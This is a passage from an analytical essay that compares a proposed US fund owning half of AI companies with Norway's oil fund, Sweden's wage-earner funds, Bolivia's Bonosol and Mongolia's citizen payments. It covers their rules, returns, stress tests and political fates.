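Norwegian politicians face this temptation too. The same budget deal cut the price of diesel by a krone a litre, or 1.25 kroner with sales tax. Norwegian parties compete over childcare fees and fuel prices much as Alaskan candidates compete over the size of the dividend, though the Norwegian debate doesn't centre on a single figure.

### Four limits on what the fund can control

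Norway's fund may invest only abroad. This limits how much the oil money pushes up the krone, and makes it harder for a minister to use the fund to rescue a factory in his home town. The AI fund would mostly own American companies, and Congress would both regulate those companies and spend the fund's money.

Norway's fund may own no more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company except a property company, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The AI fund would own 50 percent of every company it held. If Congress applied Norway's cap to the companies in Sanders's estimate, the AI fund would have at most $1.4 trillion of stock, and a 5 percent draw would come to $206 a person.

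Norway's fund also spreads its money over thousands of companies. The white paper describes an index that covers much of the world's stock market, with 70 percent of the fund in shares and the rest mainly in bonds. The AI fund would begin with shares in one industry and no bonds.

The last limit is on who makes the decisions. The finance ministry sets the mandate, including how much to hold in shares, and parliament approves the most important choices. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund and votes its shares without asking the ministry. It must seek the highest return possible at an acceptable risk, whereas the Sanders bill would give the Commission five goals, none of which is a high return.

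Norges Bank can depart only slightly from the ministry's index, and about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on that index. This approach is very cheap, with management costing 0.038 percent of the fund in 2025. The same rate on a $7 trillion fund would be about $2.7 billion a year, or $8 per American. A Commission that had to supervise directors at every large AI company would probably cost more per dollar managed, though the total would still be small.

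The fund uses its votes even where its stakes are small. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. It owned only about 1 percent of the company, and the other shareholders approved the package easily. A fund with half the votes could have stopped it. Norway designed its fund to avoid having real power over companies, so the arrangement is much too weak for anyone who wants the public to have that power over AI companies.

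### When ethics reached the technology companies

The fund has followed government ethical guidelines since 2004. They rule out companies that make certain products, such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, or that are involved in serious wrongdoing, such as grave human rights abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude, and Norges Bank makes the final decision.

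For about twenty years this caused only occasional trouble abroad, until the war in Gaza. In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, the American company whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to destroy Palestinian property. The fund's stake in Caterpillar was a little over 1 percent, worth about $2 billion. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the decision.

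The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, was more worried that the council might next recommend excluding Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because they sell computing services to the Israeli government. The fund would then have to sell some of its largest holdings and could no longer follow the world stock market even approximately.

On 4 November 2025 parliament asked the government to review the guidelines. Three days later the ministry introduced temporary ones. Under these, the council still looks for companies that break the guidelines, but it only informs Norges Bank, which may raise the matter with the company. According to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear-weapons group ICAN Norge, the fund currently cannot exclude any company on ethical grounds. The group also complains that the change skipped the usual committee stage in parliament.

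A commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, delivered its review on 15 October 2026. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that it would:

- let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France
- allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones
- keep most of the present climate requirements.

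It would also give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up with companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Critics responded with "verbal blasts", above all against the proposal on nuclear weapons, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that letting economic concerns prevail would weaken the climate rules in practice. The proposals now go out for public consultation before the government takes them to parliament, and the temporary guidelines apply until a new framework is in place.

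Stoltenberg had a reasonable case. The white paper warns that other countries may see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy and react against it. The fund pays for more than a quarter of the budget, so a quarrel with Washington could cost Norwegians a great deal. But the government kept the rules while they applied to companies the fund could easily do without, and suspended them when they threatened companies it needed.

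This dispute is better evidence for Schneier and Nathan Sanders's worry that governments will be lenient with companies they invest in than their own example, Norway's climate policy. Norway owned around 1 percent of the technology companies and did not regulate them in the United States. An American government that owned half of each company, with millions of voters waiting for the payments, would have far more to lose from being strict. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian dispute was about selling shares, while the Commission would mainly use its votes and could demand changes from a company without giving up the investment.

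### What an AI crash would do to Norway

Norway's fund already owns a good deal of the AI industry, though it didn't set out to. Its index gives more weight to bigger companies, and the United States makes up slightly more than half of the index. When investors bid up Nvidia's shares, Nvidia becomes a larger part of the fund.

The seven biggest American technology companies were worth about $21 trillion at the end of 2025. The fund owned a little over 1 percent of each, so it had roughly $250 billion in them, about an eighth of its value. Not all of that depends on AI, because Apple mostly sells phones and Tesla mostly sells cars. But the figure also leaves out chipmakers such as TSMC and Broadcom, and the many power and construction companies that now rely on data centres.

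Nvidia's market value fell by $3 trillion in the autumn of 2026. With a stake of about 1.3 percent, Norway's fund would have lost around $39 billion, less than 2 percent of its value. The AI fund would have owned half of Nvidia and lost $1.5 trillion, more than a fifth of its starting value.

A crash across the whole industry would be much worse for Norway, because other shares would fall too. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, tests how its holdings would fare in several disasters. In its "AI correction" scenario, companies' enormous spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Investors expect lower future profits and demand a higher return for owning shares. People who have lost money spend less, lenders become nervous, and the fall spreads far beyond technology. Central banks then cut interest rates, which raises the value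 of bonds.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* applies this to what the fund owned at the end of 2025:

| | Value (billion kroner) | Change | Gain or loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund, including cash and currency | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

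The loss comes to about 1.3 million kroner per Norwegian, or nearly $140,000. The same holdings would lose less, 30 percent, in a repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis. In August 2026, DW reported a much lower figure, around 18 percent, also from the managers' own testing. That figure may come from an earlier test, since the managers say they made this scenario more severe than the previous year's. They did so because AI spending had grown and the stock market had become more concentrated.

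The managers deliberately test unlikely events rather than forecast likely ones, and they have to guess how far a disappointment in AI would spread. They also assume that bonds would gain value in an AI crash, whereas shares and bonds fall together in their other three scenarios, which involve trade blocs, government debt and extreme weather. The fund loses 37 percent if the world economy splits into trade blocs, slightly more than in the AI crash, and the managers warn that the loss could be even larger if the split also ruined the returns on AI.

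After the AI crash, the fund would have about 13,850 billion kroner left. Three percent of that is 415 billion, compared with the 579 billion the government planned to spend from the fund in 2026. To get back within the rule, the government would eventually have to raise taxes or cut spending by a combined 164 billion kroner a year, about 7.6 percent of the budget. It would have several years to do this, and oil income would still be coming in.

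If AI shares fell by the same 53 percent, the most Congress could spend under the Sanders bill would drop to $484 a person after a full year at the lower price. AI shares would presumably fall further than the average share in a crash that AI caused.

Nicolai Tangen, the Norwegian fund's chief executive, is more worried about a long slump. In a speech covered by Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*, he said that a "lost decade" would be the ultimate test of the fund. Tax revenue would fall and spending on unemployment benefits would rise just as the fund could provide less money, so politicians would have strong reasons to keep withdrawing more than the rule allows. If they kept withdrawing 579 billion kroner a year for ten years after the AI crash, and the fund earned nothing, they would use up about 42 percent of what remained after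 the crash, not counting new oil money.

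## Sweden: companies made to pay into collective share funds

In the 1970s Swedish trade unions proposed making companies hand over their own shares. Norway's state took half of many oil fields but never required this. The Swedish plan is the closest precedent for the share levy in Sanders's bill, but Sweden never carried it out. Parliament instead enacted a cash tax. Five small funds used the money to buy shares, and a new government abolished the funds after eight years.

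### Equal pay and "excess profits"

The idea grew out of the way Swedish unions set wages. From the 1950s the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) tried to win the same pay for the same work at every employer, whatever each could afford. Suppose a car factory could pay its welders 120 kronor an hour and a struggling shipyard only 90. If LO negotiated 100 kronor for both, the shipyard had to become more efficient or close, and the government helped its workers move to better jobs. The car factory paid 20 kronor an hour less than it could have.

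Those 20 kronor went to the factory's owners. Rudolf Meidner, an LO economist who had helped design the wage policy, called this the problem of "excess profits" in *Employee Investment Funds* (1978). He thought the policy's success was making the problem worse. If the welders held back, shareholders got richer and low-paid workers elsewhere gained nothing, but taking the extra money would end equal pay.

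Meidner and two colleagues presented a solution on 27 August 1975, according to Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025), and LO's congress adopted it the following June. Each company with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares every year, worth 20 percent of its pre-tax profit, to union-run funds. The company would keep the cash and could spend it on new machines, but the unions would own a little more of the company.

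No worker would own a piece of the funds, and the funds could never sell their shares. The funds would spend much of their dividend income on education, research and culture for the labour movement, according to Ikebe (2022) in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*. "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power," Meidner told a union magazine in an interview quoted by Westerberg (2022) in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*.

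### How long the funds would take to own half

Meidner's report gives the example of a company worth 100,000 kronor that makes a profit of 10,000. It pays 4,000 in tax and dividends and keeps the other 6,000. The fund receives 2,000 of that as new shares. At the end of the year the company is worth 106,000 kronor and the fund owns 1.9 percent of it. The next year the original owners lose another 1.9 percent of what they have left, and so on.

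If the company always splits its profit in the same way, the time the fund needs to reach half depends only on how profitable the company is:

| Yearly profit as a share of the company's value | Years until the fund owns half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 71 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 20% | 19 |

The Sanders bill would reach the same point within months. It would also take half of a company that had never made a profit, such as OpenAI, which would have owed Meidner's funds nothing. But Meidner set no upper limit on the funds' ownership, and after 50 years at a 10 percent profit they would own 62 percent of a company.

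Meidner's plan was also easier on companies that needed new investors. The AI fund would get its matching shares free, but Meidner's funds would have had to pay for their part of any ordinary share issue. He wanted the funds to set aside about a quarter of their dividends for this.

How fast the fund gains ownership also depends on how the shares are valued. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its latest rate, and 20 percent of that is $52 billion. If the market values Nvidia at $4 trillion, the fund would gain 1.3 percent of the company a year and need more than 50 years to reach half. But Meidner wanted to value shares by the company's actual assets, because he feared that large shareholders would manipulate the stock price. Nvidia's assets are worth far less than its shares, so the fund would own half the company much sooner under his method.

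The unions would have had influence over companies long before their funds owned half the shares. Erixon and Hortlund (2005), in *Ett Sverige med Meidners löntagarfonder*, applied the plan to the profits of 16 large Swedish companies from 1980 to 2000, assuming that the funds would spend all their dividends on more shares. By 2000 the funds would have owned an average of 39 percent of the companies, and more than half of five of them, including Electrolux. But they would already have been Volvo's largest owner by 1982, because its biggest shareholder had only 6 percent of the votes.

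OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's 8 Trillion Question* cites an older projection that workers would have working control of Volvo in five years and a majority within twenty. In Erixon and Hortlund's calculation, the funds held 42 percent of Volvo after twenty years and never reached a majority.

### What parliament enacted in 1983

LO needed its political allies, the Social Democrats, to turn the plan into law. Their leader, Olof Palme, and their economic spokesman, Kjell-Olof Feldt, did not want unions to own most of Swedish industry. Feldt thought Sweden was consuming too much and investing too little, and he saw the funds as a way to raise money for companies. In 1981 the party and LO agreed on his version, in which the funds would buy shares on the stock market instead of receiving newly issued ones.

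The Social Democrats won the 1982 election and passed the law in December 1983. During the final debate, a newspaper photographer used a long lens to photograph Feldt, by then finance minister, writing a rhyme that began by calling the funds shit. He later said he was being ironic.

The money came from two taxes:

- 20 percent of a company's profits above 500,000 kronor, which the company could deduct from its ordinary corporate tax
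- an extra 0.2 percent of wages, which employers paid as part of their pension contributions.

Five regional funds would each receive 400 million kronor a year until 1990, and they could invest only in Sweden. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, a limit that fell to 6 percent in 1989. A fund could pass up to half of its votes to the local union. Five funds with 8 percent each could in theory have controlled a large company together, but they never tried to.

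At the end of 1991 the five funds were worth 20.1 billion kronor. Their listed shares were worth 14.4 billion, or 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock market. Counted together, the funds were the market's eighth-largest owner. Meidner himself thought they hardly differed from ordinary investment companies.

The funds had little say in how companies were run. In 1990 one fund, a big investor in the clothing chain H&M, asked to put an outside candidate on the board. Stefan Persson, the majority owner, had enough votes to refuse and did so. A fund with half the votes, as in the Sanders bill, would not need another owner's permission.

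The funds earned mediocre returns. Sweden's national auditors calculated that they had done 5 percent worse than a comparable share index, while the national insurance board put the gap at 1.5 percent. But *Swedish Wage-Earner Funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that the funds generally met their financial goals. Most of the disagreement comes from the periods covered. The paper's figures stop in 1989, when the funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of their target. Share prices then fell sharply, and by the end of 1991 the funds were 2.3 billion behind.

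Business owners also made the job harder. The steel company Avesta kept one of the funds from buying its shares when the company listed on the stock market in 1987, according to a member of that fund's board. The first managing director of the northern fund received anonymous hate mail.

### The campaign against the funds

The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) began campaigning against the funds in 1978 and intensified the campaign after 1981. It borrowed the labour movement's methods, including mass rallies and slogans urging people to take a stand. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm, equivalent as a share of population to three or four million Americans.

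Between September 1981 and August 1982, the share of Swedes who opposed the funds rose from 38 to 57 percent, while the share who supported them fell from 27 to 15 percent. Many people had no opinion, and few chose their party because of the issue. Voters ranked the funds sixth among their concerns in 1982 and sixteenth in 1985, and the Social Democrats won the elections in both years.

Employers became less worried too. In 1983, 72 percent of entrepreneurs called the funds the biggest threat they faced. By 1988 only 14 percent did, according to a poll that SAF commissioned. Employers had seen that the funds could not take over their companies.

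### Where the money went

The centre-right parties won the election of September 1991. On 4 October, exactly eight years after the march, the new prime minister, Carl Bildt, told parliament that he would abolish the funds. His government's first bill abolished them.

The government wanted to spread the money so widely that the Social Democrats could never put the funds back together. By the end of 1994 it had given away about 27 billion kronor, more than the funds had been worth in 1991, because share prices had recovered. The main payments were:

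- 6.5 billion kronor to two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure
- about 10 billion to research foundations, followed by another 8 billion later in 1994
- 1.7 billion to turn two state universities into private foundations.

Some of the money went back to the companies that had paid the tax. Those that had paid the most became major shareholders in Atle and Bure, and about 16,000 smaller firms received shares in regional investment companies. Bure later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools, a use very different from what Meidner had intended.

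After a change of government, Sweden took about three years to end the levy and give away the assets. A later Congress could do the same to an AI fund. It could also return the shares to the companies, which would immediately make the remaining shareholders richer.

### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about who defeated Meidner's plan. Westerberg emphasises the employers, who saw the funds as a threat to their existence and refused to compromise, which led the Social Democrats to keep softening the plan. Ikebe blames the Social Democratic leaders. *Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden* (del Rosal, 2025) blames both business and part of the party.

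The dates support Ikebe's account of Meidner's own plan. Feldt had been arguing against the plan inside the party since 1977, and employers did not begin a concerted campaign until April 1978. The great march of 1983 was against a later version that could no longer take over companies. Employers probably did help to get the 8 percent cap and the 1990 end date, which the government added only in 1983.

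But the owners could also exert influence without marching, through their investment decisions. Feldt worried that the plan would discourage private investment while the economy still depended on it. Any government that takes shares from investors has to consider how they will respond.

Union control put off some people who might have liked shared ownership. The plan gave power to union organisations more than to individual employees, and many workers would have got little of it. About 95 percent of the hotel and restaurant union's members worked in places with fewer than 20 employees, well below Meidner's threshold. The main confederation of white-collar unions never backed the funds, after a strong campaign against them inside one of its largest member unions.

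The timing was also bad. Meidner designed the plan for an economy in which big exporters earned more than they needed. Between 1974 and 1976 wages rose by 40 percent, and Sweden's steelworks and shipyards were soon in deep trouble. With companies closing, it was hard to convince people that profits were excessive. Timing also weakened Feldt's argument that industry needed the funds' capital, because Sweden deregulated its financial markets in the mid-1980s and companies could easily raise money elsewhere.

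The funds offered workers no individual payment. In 1981 Leif Blomberg, the head of the metalworkers' union, demanded a direct financial link between the funds and each worker. Meidner had rejected this because workers who cashed in their shares would give up the power that came with them. He argued that a washing machine or a holiday home would not change who ran the economy. Union members had seemed to agree in a 1975 survey, in which 95 percent wanted to use the dividends collectively, but those surveyed were taking part in LO's own study campaign.

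The funds Sweden set up were too small for payouts to win much loyalty. Paying out 5 percent of their 20.1 billion kronor each year would have given each of the 8.6 million Swedes about 117 kronor, or roughly $20 at the time. Meidner's plan could have paid much more. Erixon and Hortlund estimate that his funds would have owned about 1,290 billion kronor of listed shares by 2000. A 5 percent payout would then have been about 7,200 kronor a person, a little under $800. But like the AI fund, his funds would have had trouble raising the cash for such payouts.

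The lack of a payment explains the funds' quiet disappearance better than it explains the failure of Meidner's plan. When Bildt abolished them, no household lost any income. An Alaskan governor who tried to abolish the Permanent Fund would face hundreds of thousands of angry recipients. Norway's fund has survived without paying anyone because all the large parties want to keep it. Sweden's funds had neither payments nor that broad political support. Sanders offers a payment, but his bill also begins with the part of Meidner's plan that Sweden's own Social Democrats considered too radical.

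### Whether investors would have left

Sweden never imposed the share levy, so nobody can measure how it would have affected investment. The 1983 taxes are poor evidence of its likely effect. The funds received 2 billion kronor a year, less than half a percent of the stock market's value in 1991, and companies could deduct the profits tax.

The most detailed prediction comes from Erixon and Hortlund, who wrote for Timbro, a think tank that SAF launched in 1978. They argue that owners who expected to lose their company would first take out as much money as they could. In their example, shareholders want a return of 7 percent after tax, but the levy reduces what they get to 5.6 percent. The company makes up the difference by paying out its own capital. After 20 years it has lost a quarter of its capital, and the fund takes over in about 20 years instead of 35 because its new shares are a larger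 part of a smaller company.

They also consider SKF, a maker of ball bearings. If its owners had stopped replacing worn-out machines and paid themselves the company's reserves, its assets would have shrunk by 30 percent. The fund would then have held a majority of the shares after seven years instead of eighteen. This example assumes that SKF would have earned the same profit throughout, which seems unlikely for a company with worn-out machines. With lower profits, the fund would have grown more slowly.

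The basic worry is still reasonable. Meidner acknowledged in his report that if parliament introduced the plan amid strong political disagreement, owners might panic and sell their shares, refuse to invest or strip their companies of assets. He thought taxes and industrial policy could deal with this. Ikebe, who sympathises with the plan, thinks Meidner underestimated the danger, because strong disagreement was almost certain.

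Erixon and Hortlund also think companies would have moved their headquarters abroad and made their new investments there. Meidner's levy applied only to profits made in Sweden, and he acknowledged in his report that multinationals could understate those profits by adjusting the prices their subsidiaries charged one another. A levy on shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, is harder to avoid this way because it does not depend on reported profit.

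A sudden levy also gives owners less time to take assets out of the company than Meidner's plan, which gave them decades. Under the Sanders bill, the original owners would lose half at once but could keep the rest, so they would still have a reason to look after the business. The matching rule would weaken that advantage by discouraging new investment.

### Smaller share levies since 2018

Furåker (2016) thought it unlikely that anything like the funds would return to Swedish politics in the foreseeable future. In September 2018 Britain's Labour Party proposed a similar scheme, "inclusive ownership funds" for companies with more than 250 employees. Each company would transfer 1 percent of its shares a year to a fund for its workers, up to 10 percent. Each worker would receive up to £500 a year in dividends, and the government would take anything above that. Labour lost the 2019 election.

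Sanders made a similar proposal in October 2019, while running for president. It covered every listed company and any other company with more than $100 million in revenue or assets. Each would issue at least 2 percent of its stock a year to a fund until its employees owned 20 percent. The employees would elect the fund's trustees and receive the company dividends.

Both plans would have tied workers' dividends to their own employer, which Meidner had avoided because he wanted welders at a profitable factory to share with those at a struggling one. At OpenAI, a few thousand employees would collect the dividends from a fifth of the company, while a translator who had lost work to its products would get nothing. Sanders's 2026 bill deals with this by giving the shares to the public, but it also raises the stake from 20 to 50 percent and drops the ten-year transition.

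Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* made the proposal that most resembles a national AI fund. His American Equity Fund would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and privately owned land at 2.5 percent, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund each year.

| Proposal | Shares handed over | Limit | Time needed |
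|---|---|---|---|
| Meidner, 1976 | 20% of profit a year | None | 36 years to reach half, at a 10% profit |
| Labour, 2018 | 1% of the company a year | 10% | 10 years |
| Sanders, 2019 | At least 2% a year | 20% | Up to 10 years |
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% a year | None | About 28 years to reach half |
| Sanders, 2026 | Half of the company | 50% | Months |

Altman's tax has no upper limit. A company that paid it by issuing new shares would have given away half of its stock after about 28 years, sooner than a typical company would have under Meidner's plan. The 5 percent of OpenAI that he reportedly offered the government in 2026 equals about two years of the tax he proposed in 2021.

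Altman would have avoided a single powerful owner by distributing shares to individual citizens. But people who need money tend to sell their shares, and after enough sales ownership could become about as concentrated as it was before.

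## Bolivia and Mongolia: shares held for citizens and payments promised early

Sweden's funds bought shares but paid citizens nothing. Bolivia in the 1990s and Mongolia after 2008 promised citizens payments before the companies meant to fund them were earning enough to do so, and keeping the promise required borrowing in both countries.

### How Bolivia split its state companies

Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada became president of Bolivia in 1993 and wanted private investors to run the country's big state companies. Privatisation was controversial, so he called his plan "capitalisation". Each investor bought new shares in a company, and the money went to the company, not to the government.

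Suppose a state telephone company is worth $100 million, and an investor puts in another $100 million in return for half of the shares. The state gives up control, but its half is still worth $100 million because the company is now worth $200 million. The Sanders levy would also leave the original owners with half of the shares, but the company would receive nothing for the other half.

*The political economy of universal pensions in Bolivia* (Müller, 2016) describes how investors then took over the oil and gas, electricity, telephone and railway companies and the national airline. Employees bought an average of 4.2 percent of the shares, which left the state with 45.8 percent. Sánchez de Lozada had promised that Bolivians would keep at least 51 percent. The state's shares went into a collective fund for everyone who was an adult at the end of 1995, and two private pension companies managed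 it.

The government had planned to give people the shares themselves. In 1996 it decided instead to use the company dividends for a yearly payment, the *Bonosol*, to everyone over 65. The payment was 1,300 bolivianos ($248), about 27 percent of Bolivia's income per person. The same law replaced the public pension system with private accounts, which pensioners' groups and trade unions opposed. The Bonosol made it harder for them to fight the law. The pensioners' federation admitted that it was demanding the law's repeal while defending the payment the law created.

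Bolivia already owned these companies, so it took nothing from private shareholders. But like the proposed AI fund, its fund held close to half of a small group of companies and relied on their dividends.

### Dividends that covered half the cost

Payments began in May 1997, shortly before a general election, which Sánchez de Lozada's party lost. Gamboa Rivera (2006), in *Evaluación de la sostenibilidad del pago del Bonosol*, a study for the Bolivian government's policy analysis unit, compares the official assumptions with what happened:

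| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People who collected the payment | 295,000 | 364,000 |
| Value of the fund | $1,675m | $1,520m |
| Yearly return | about 10% | less than 5% |

The population statistics were wrong, and some people lied about their age or collected the money while living abroad. Officials had also counted the employees' shares as part of the fund.

The payments cost $94 million, and the fund received only $46 million in company dividends. The law let the managers sell shares, but the shares did not trade on the stock market. The managers borrowed the other $48 million from Bolivian banks at interest rates of 11.25 to 11.75 percent, with the fund's shares as security, and had to repay most of it within a year.

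The Bonosol therefore cost about 6 percent of the fund's value, while the fund received 3 percent in dividends. The AI fund would start with a larger gap between payments and dividend income.

The managers expected dividends of $35 million in 1998. They would have needed $94 million for the next Bonosol and $56 million to repay the banks with interest, plus fees and funeral grants, so they were $128 million short. The pension regulator told them to use workers' insurance premiums. They refused in a public statement on 10 January 1998, adding that the loans had gone against their judgement as fund managers and that they would not borrow again. Sánchez de Lozada's party replied with a plan that relied on selling $59 million of shares. The new president, Hugo Banzer, stopped the payment that month.

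The United States could borrow on much better terms than Bolivian pension managers, so a shortfall would not stop an American payment within a year. A shortfall would also do less harm to the people expecting the money, because $1,000 is about 1 percent of American income per person. But Bolivia's problem was easier in one way, because only one Bolivian in 22 collected the Bonosol. If the government had divided the same $94 million among the whole population, each person would have received about $12.

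### Cut to $60, then restored for an election

Banzer's government replaced the Bonosol with the *Bolivida*, worth $60 a year. Older people waited until December 2000 for the first payment. The fund paid for it without loans or share sales, but had to use all of its dividends, not just the 30 percent that the law set aside.

Banzer had promised the remaining 70 percent of the fund to younger adults as "popular shares", which they could sell or borrow against. He never issued them. The companies had no market price, and the government had no reliable list of who should get the shares.

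Sánchez de Lozada ran again in 2002, promised to bring back the Bonosol, and won. From 2003 it paid 1,800 bolivianos, then about $240. The gap returned with it, as these figures from Gamboa Rivera and Müller show:

| Year | Recipients | Cost | Company dividends received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 364,000 | $94m | $46m |
| 2003 | 449,000 | $105m | $84m |
| 2004 | 459,000 | $104m | $48m |

This time the government made workers' private pension accounts buy shares from the collective fund. The accounts had been earning more than 8 percent a year, while the companies earned about 3 percent. The accounts also had to pay the original capitalisation price, although the companies' book value was about 24 percent lower. Gamboa Rivera estimates that earning one percentage point less over a working life cuts a pension by 15 percent. Younger workers were therefore paying for the Bonosol with their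 retirement savings. According to Müller, the pension accounts had bought one-twelfth of the fund by the time the government gave up.

The companies' profits were too small to cover the Bonosol, even if investors had kept none of them in the companies. Between 1997 and 2004 the fund received $378 million in dividends, most of its roughly $437 million share of the profits. In 2004, their best year, the companies earned $190 million. Paying out all of it would have given the fund $86 million, still less than the Bonosol cost. A critic at a Wilson Center discussion of capitalisation had noticed this weakness, pointing out that the government must have assumed the companies would pay dividends even in the short run.

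Gamboa Rivera calculated that the fund could pay about 700 bolivianos a year indefinitely. At 1,800, it would run out between 2019 and 2022, and at least half of the people entitled to the Bonosol would never receive it. He concluded that the amount came from campaign promises, both in 1997 and after 2002. His forecast assumed that the companies would keep earning as little as they had since 1997, and he acknowledged that their value could rise a great deal. The forecast was never tested, because the next government took back the most valuable shares.

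### From company dividends to a gas tax

Protests over gas exports drove Sánchez de Lozada from office in October 2003. In 2005 Bolivia introduced a new tax on oil and gas production, and the next year President Evo Morales nationalised the industry. He moved the fund's oil and gas shares to the state energy company, and the fund lost its telephone shares in 2007. Together, the oil, gas and telephone shares had made up about 85 percent of the fund.

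Morales had guaranteed that the companies would keep paying their dividends towards the Bonosol. In the first half of 2007 the fund received $36 million, but it needed $100 million. The hydrocarbons minister called the Bonosol unsustainable and wanted the state energy company to invest its profits. Shareholders of the main pipeline company voted to spend its profits on infrastructure. The government now had other plans for the money, so public ownership had not made the companies more willing to pay dividends. The Commission in the Sanders bill might also want AI companies to use their profits for something other than dividends.

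In 2008, Morales replaced the Bonosol with the *Renta Dignidad*. It started at age 60 instead of 65 and paid 2,400 bolivianos a year, or 1,800 to people with another pension. The number of recipients rose from 493,000 to 753,000. The law set aside 30 percent of the new oil and gas tax for the payment, along with dividends from state companies. Regional governments, which had been receiving some of that tax, responded with strikes and marches.

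The payment has greatly helped the households that receive it. A 2011 survey cited by Müller found that household income per person rose by 16 percent when a member reached the qualifying age. Poverty was 13.5 percentage points lower in households that received the payment than in similar ones whose oldest member was slightly too young. Since 2009 the constitution has guaranteed an old-age pension.

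It does not guarantee the gas revenue. Energy prices fell in 2014, and the tax later brought in less. Colque (2024) reported in a Bolivian newspaper that the government had borrowed $250 million for the Renta Dignidad, about a third of its yearly cost, and that nearly all the state companies were losing money.

The borrowing has grown since then. The World Bank (2026) approved a $200 million loan for a wider programme that includes a top-up to the payments. The basic payment is now 350 bolivianos a month, about $29 at the rate of roughly 12 to the dollar shown in El Día's *Adultos mayores recibirán hasta Bs 1.100 en diciembre por la Renta Dignidad* (2026). The top-up adds 150 bolivianos a month for a year for recipients without another pension. President Rodrigo Paz's government introduced it after a government adjustment sharply raised prices in December 2025.

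On 18 September 2026 Paz signed a law approving up to $500 million from the Inter-American Development Bank. Of this, $485 million is for the Renta Dignidad, according to eju.tv's *Rige Ley que garantiza $us 500 millones para fortalecer la protección social* (2026). Part of the money is left over from earlier loans for maternal health care and Covid relief.

Economy minister Gabriel Espinoza told legislators that the $500 million would cover the payment and the top-up for almost 11 months, and that the ordinary budget would fund both from 2027. Some legislators asked why Bolivia was borrowing for payments that its most profitable companies used to fund (Chuquimia, 2026, *Gobierno destinará $us 500 millones de créditos del BID*). Bolivia will start repaying the loan in eight to ten years. The Catholic charity Cáritas told Erbol that 82 percent of Bolivia's 1.2 million older people live on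 the payment (*El 82% de los adultos mayores en el país sobrevive*, 2026).

Bolivia's payment has outlasted the fund created to finance it. Since 2002, governments of the right and the left have changed its name, amount and source of money, but none has abolished it. Jay Hammond expected Alaskans to defend their fund because it paid them, but Bolivians defended the payment, and most seem to have cared much less about who owned the shares.

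### Mongolia pays everyone in advance

Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and an economy built on coal and copper. Mining produced 28 percent of its GDP and 92 percent of its exports in 2023, according to The Star's *Mongolia defends plan to tap mining riches for new sovereign fund* (2024). In 2006, the government began using mining revenue for payments to all children. In the 2008 election campaign, politicians promised much more, including 1.5 million tögrög (well over $1,000 at the time) for every citizen.

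Commodity prices then collapsed, and Mongolia needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In return, the government agreed to give cash payments only to the poor, and parliament abolished the children's payment. But the economy soon recovered, and mining companies agreed to pay some of their future royalties early. The money went into the Human Development Fund, created in 2009. According to Development Pathways, the government used the fund to pay every citizen despite its agreement with the IMF.

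A royalty paid early works much like a loan. If a mine will owe the government $10 million in 2013 and pays it in 2010, the government can spend that money three years sooner but will collect $10 million less in 2013.

The payments to all citizens ran from February 2010 to June 2012. In 2011 each citizen received 21,000 tögrög (about $16) a month, or 252,000 over the year. The fund also paid for health insurance and student fees. Brookings, in *Mongolia's quest to balance human development in its booming mineral-based economy*, puts the fund's distributions at 16 percent of the state budget in 2010 and almost 40 percent in 2011. Sanders's $350 billion would be about 5 percent of annual US government spending.

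The payments were larger than the mines could support. Devpolicy's *Resources to cash* (2015), a summary by economists who studied the scheme, found that the payments significantly reduced poverty and inequality. But the amounts followed election promises and at times exceeded all of the government's mineral revenue, so the government borrowed the difference. When the fund closed, it owed 1.071 trillion tögrög, or about 18 monthly payments for each of the 2.8 million citizens counted in 2011. Its successor, which was meant to save for future generations, took over the debt and did not clear it until 2019, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

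### How much inflation the payments caused

Brookings reports that the IMF and the World Bank criticised the 2011 payments as a cause of Mongolia's 14 percent inflation, but inflation was already at that rate at the end of 2010, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2011 Article IV Consultation and Post-Program Monitoring* (2011). The report came out on 1 March 2011, before most of the 2011 money had been paid out. The IMF was warning that the new budget could overheat an economy that already had high inflation.

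The warning turned out to be right. In November 2012 the IMF's *Mongolia* (2012) attributed double-digit inflation to the government's expansionary budget over the past year. That budget covered much more than citizen payments, so nobody can say how much of the inflation the payments caused. Devpolicy says only that they "may have added to inflation".

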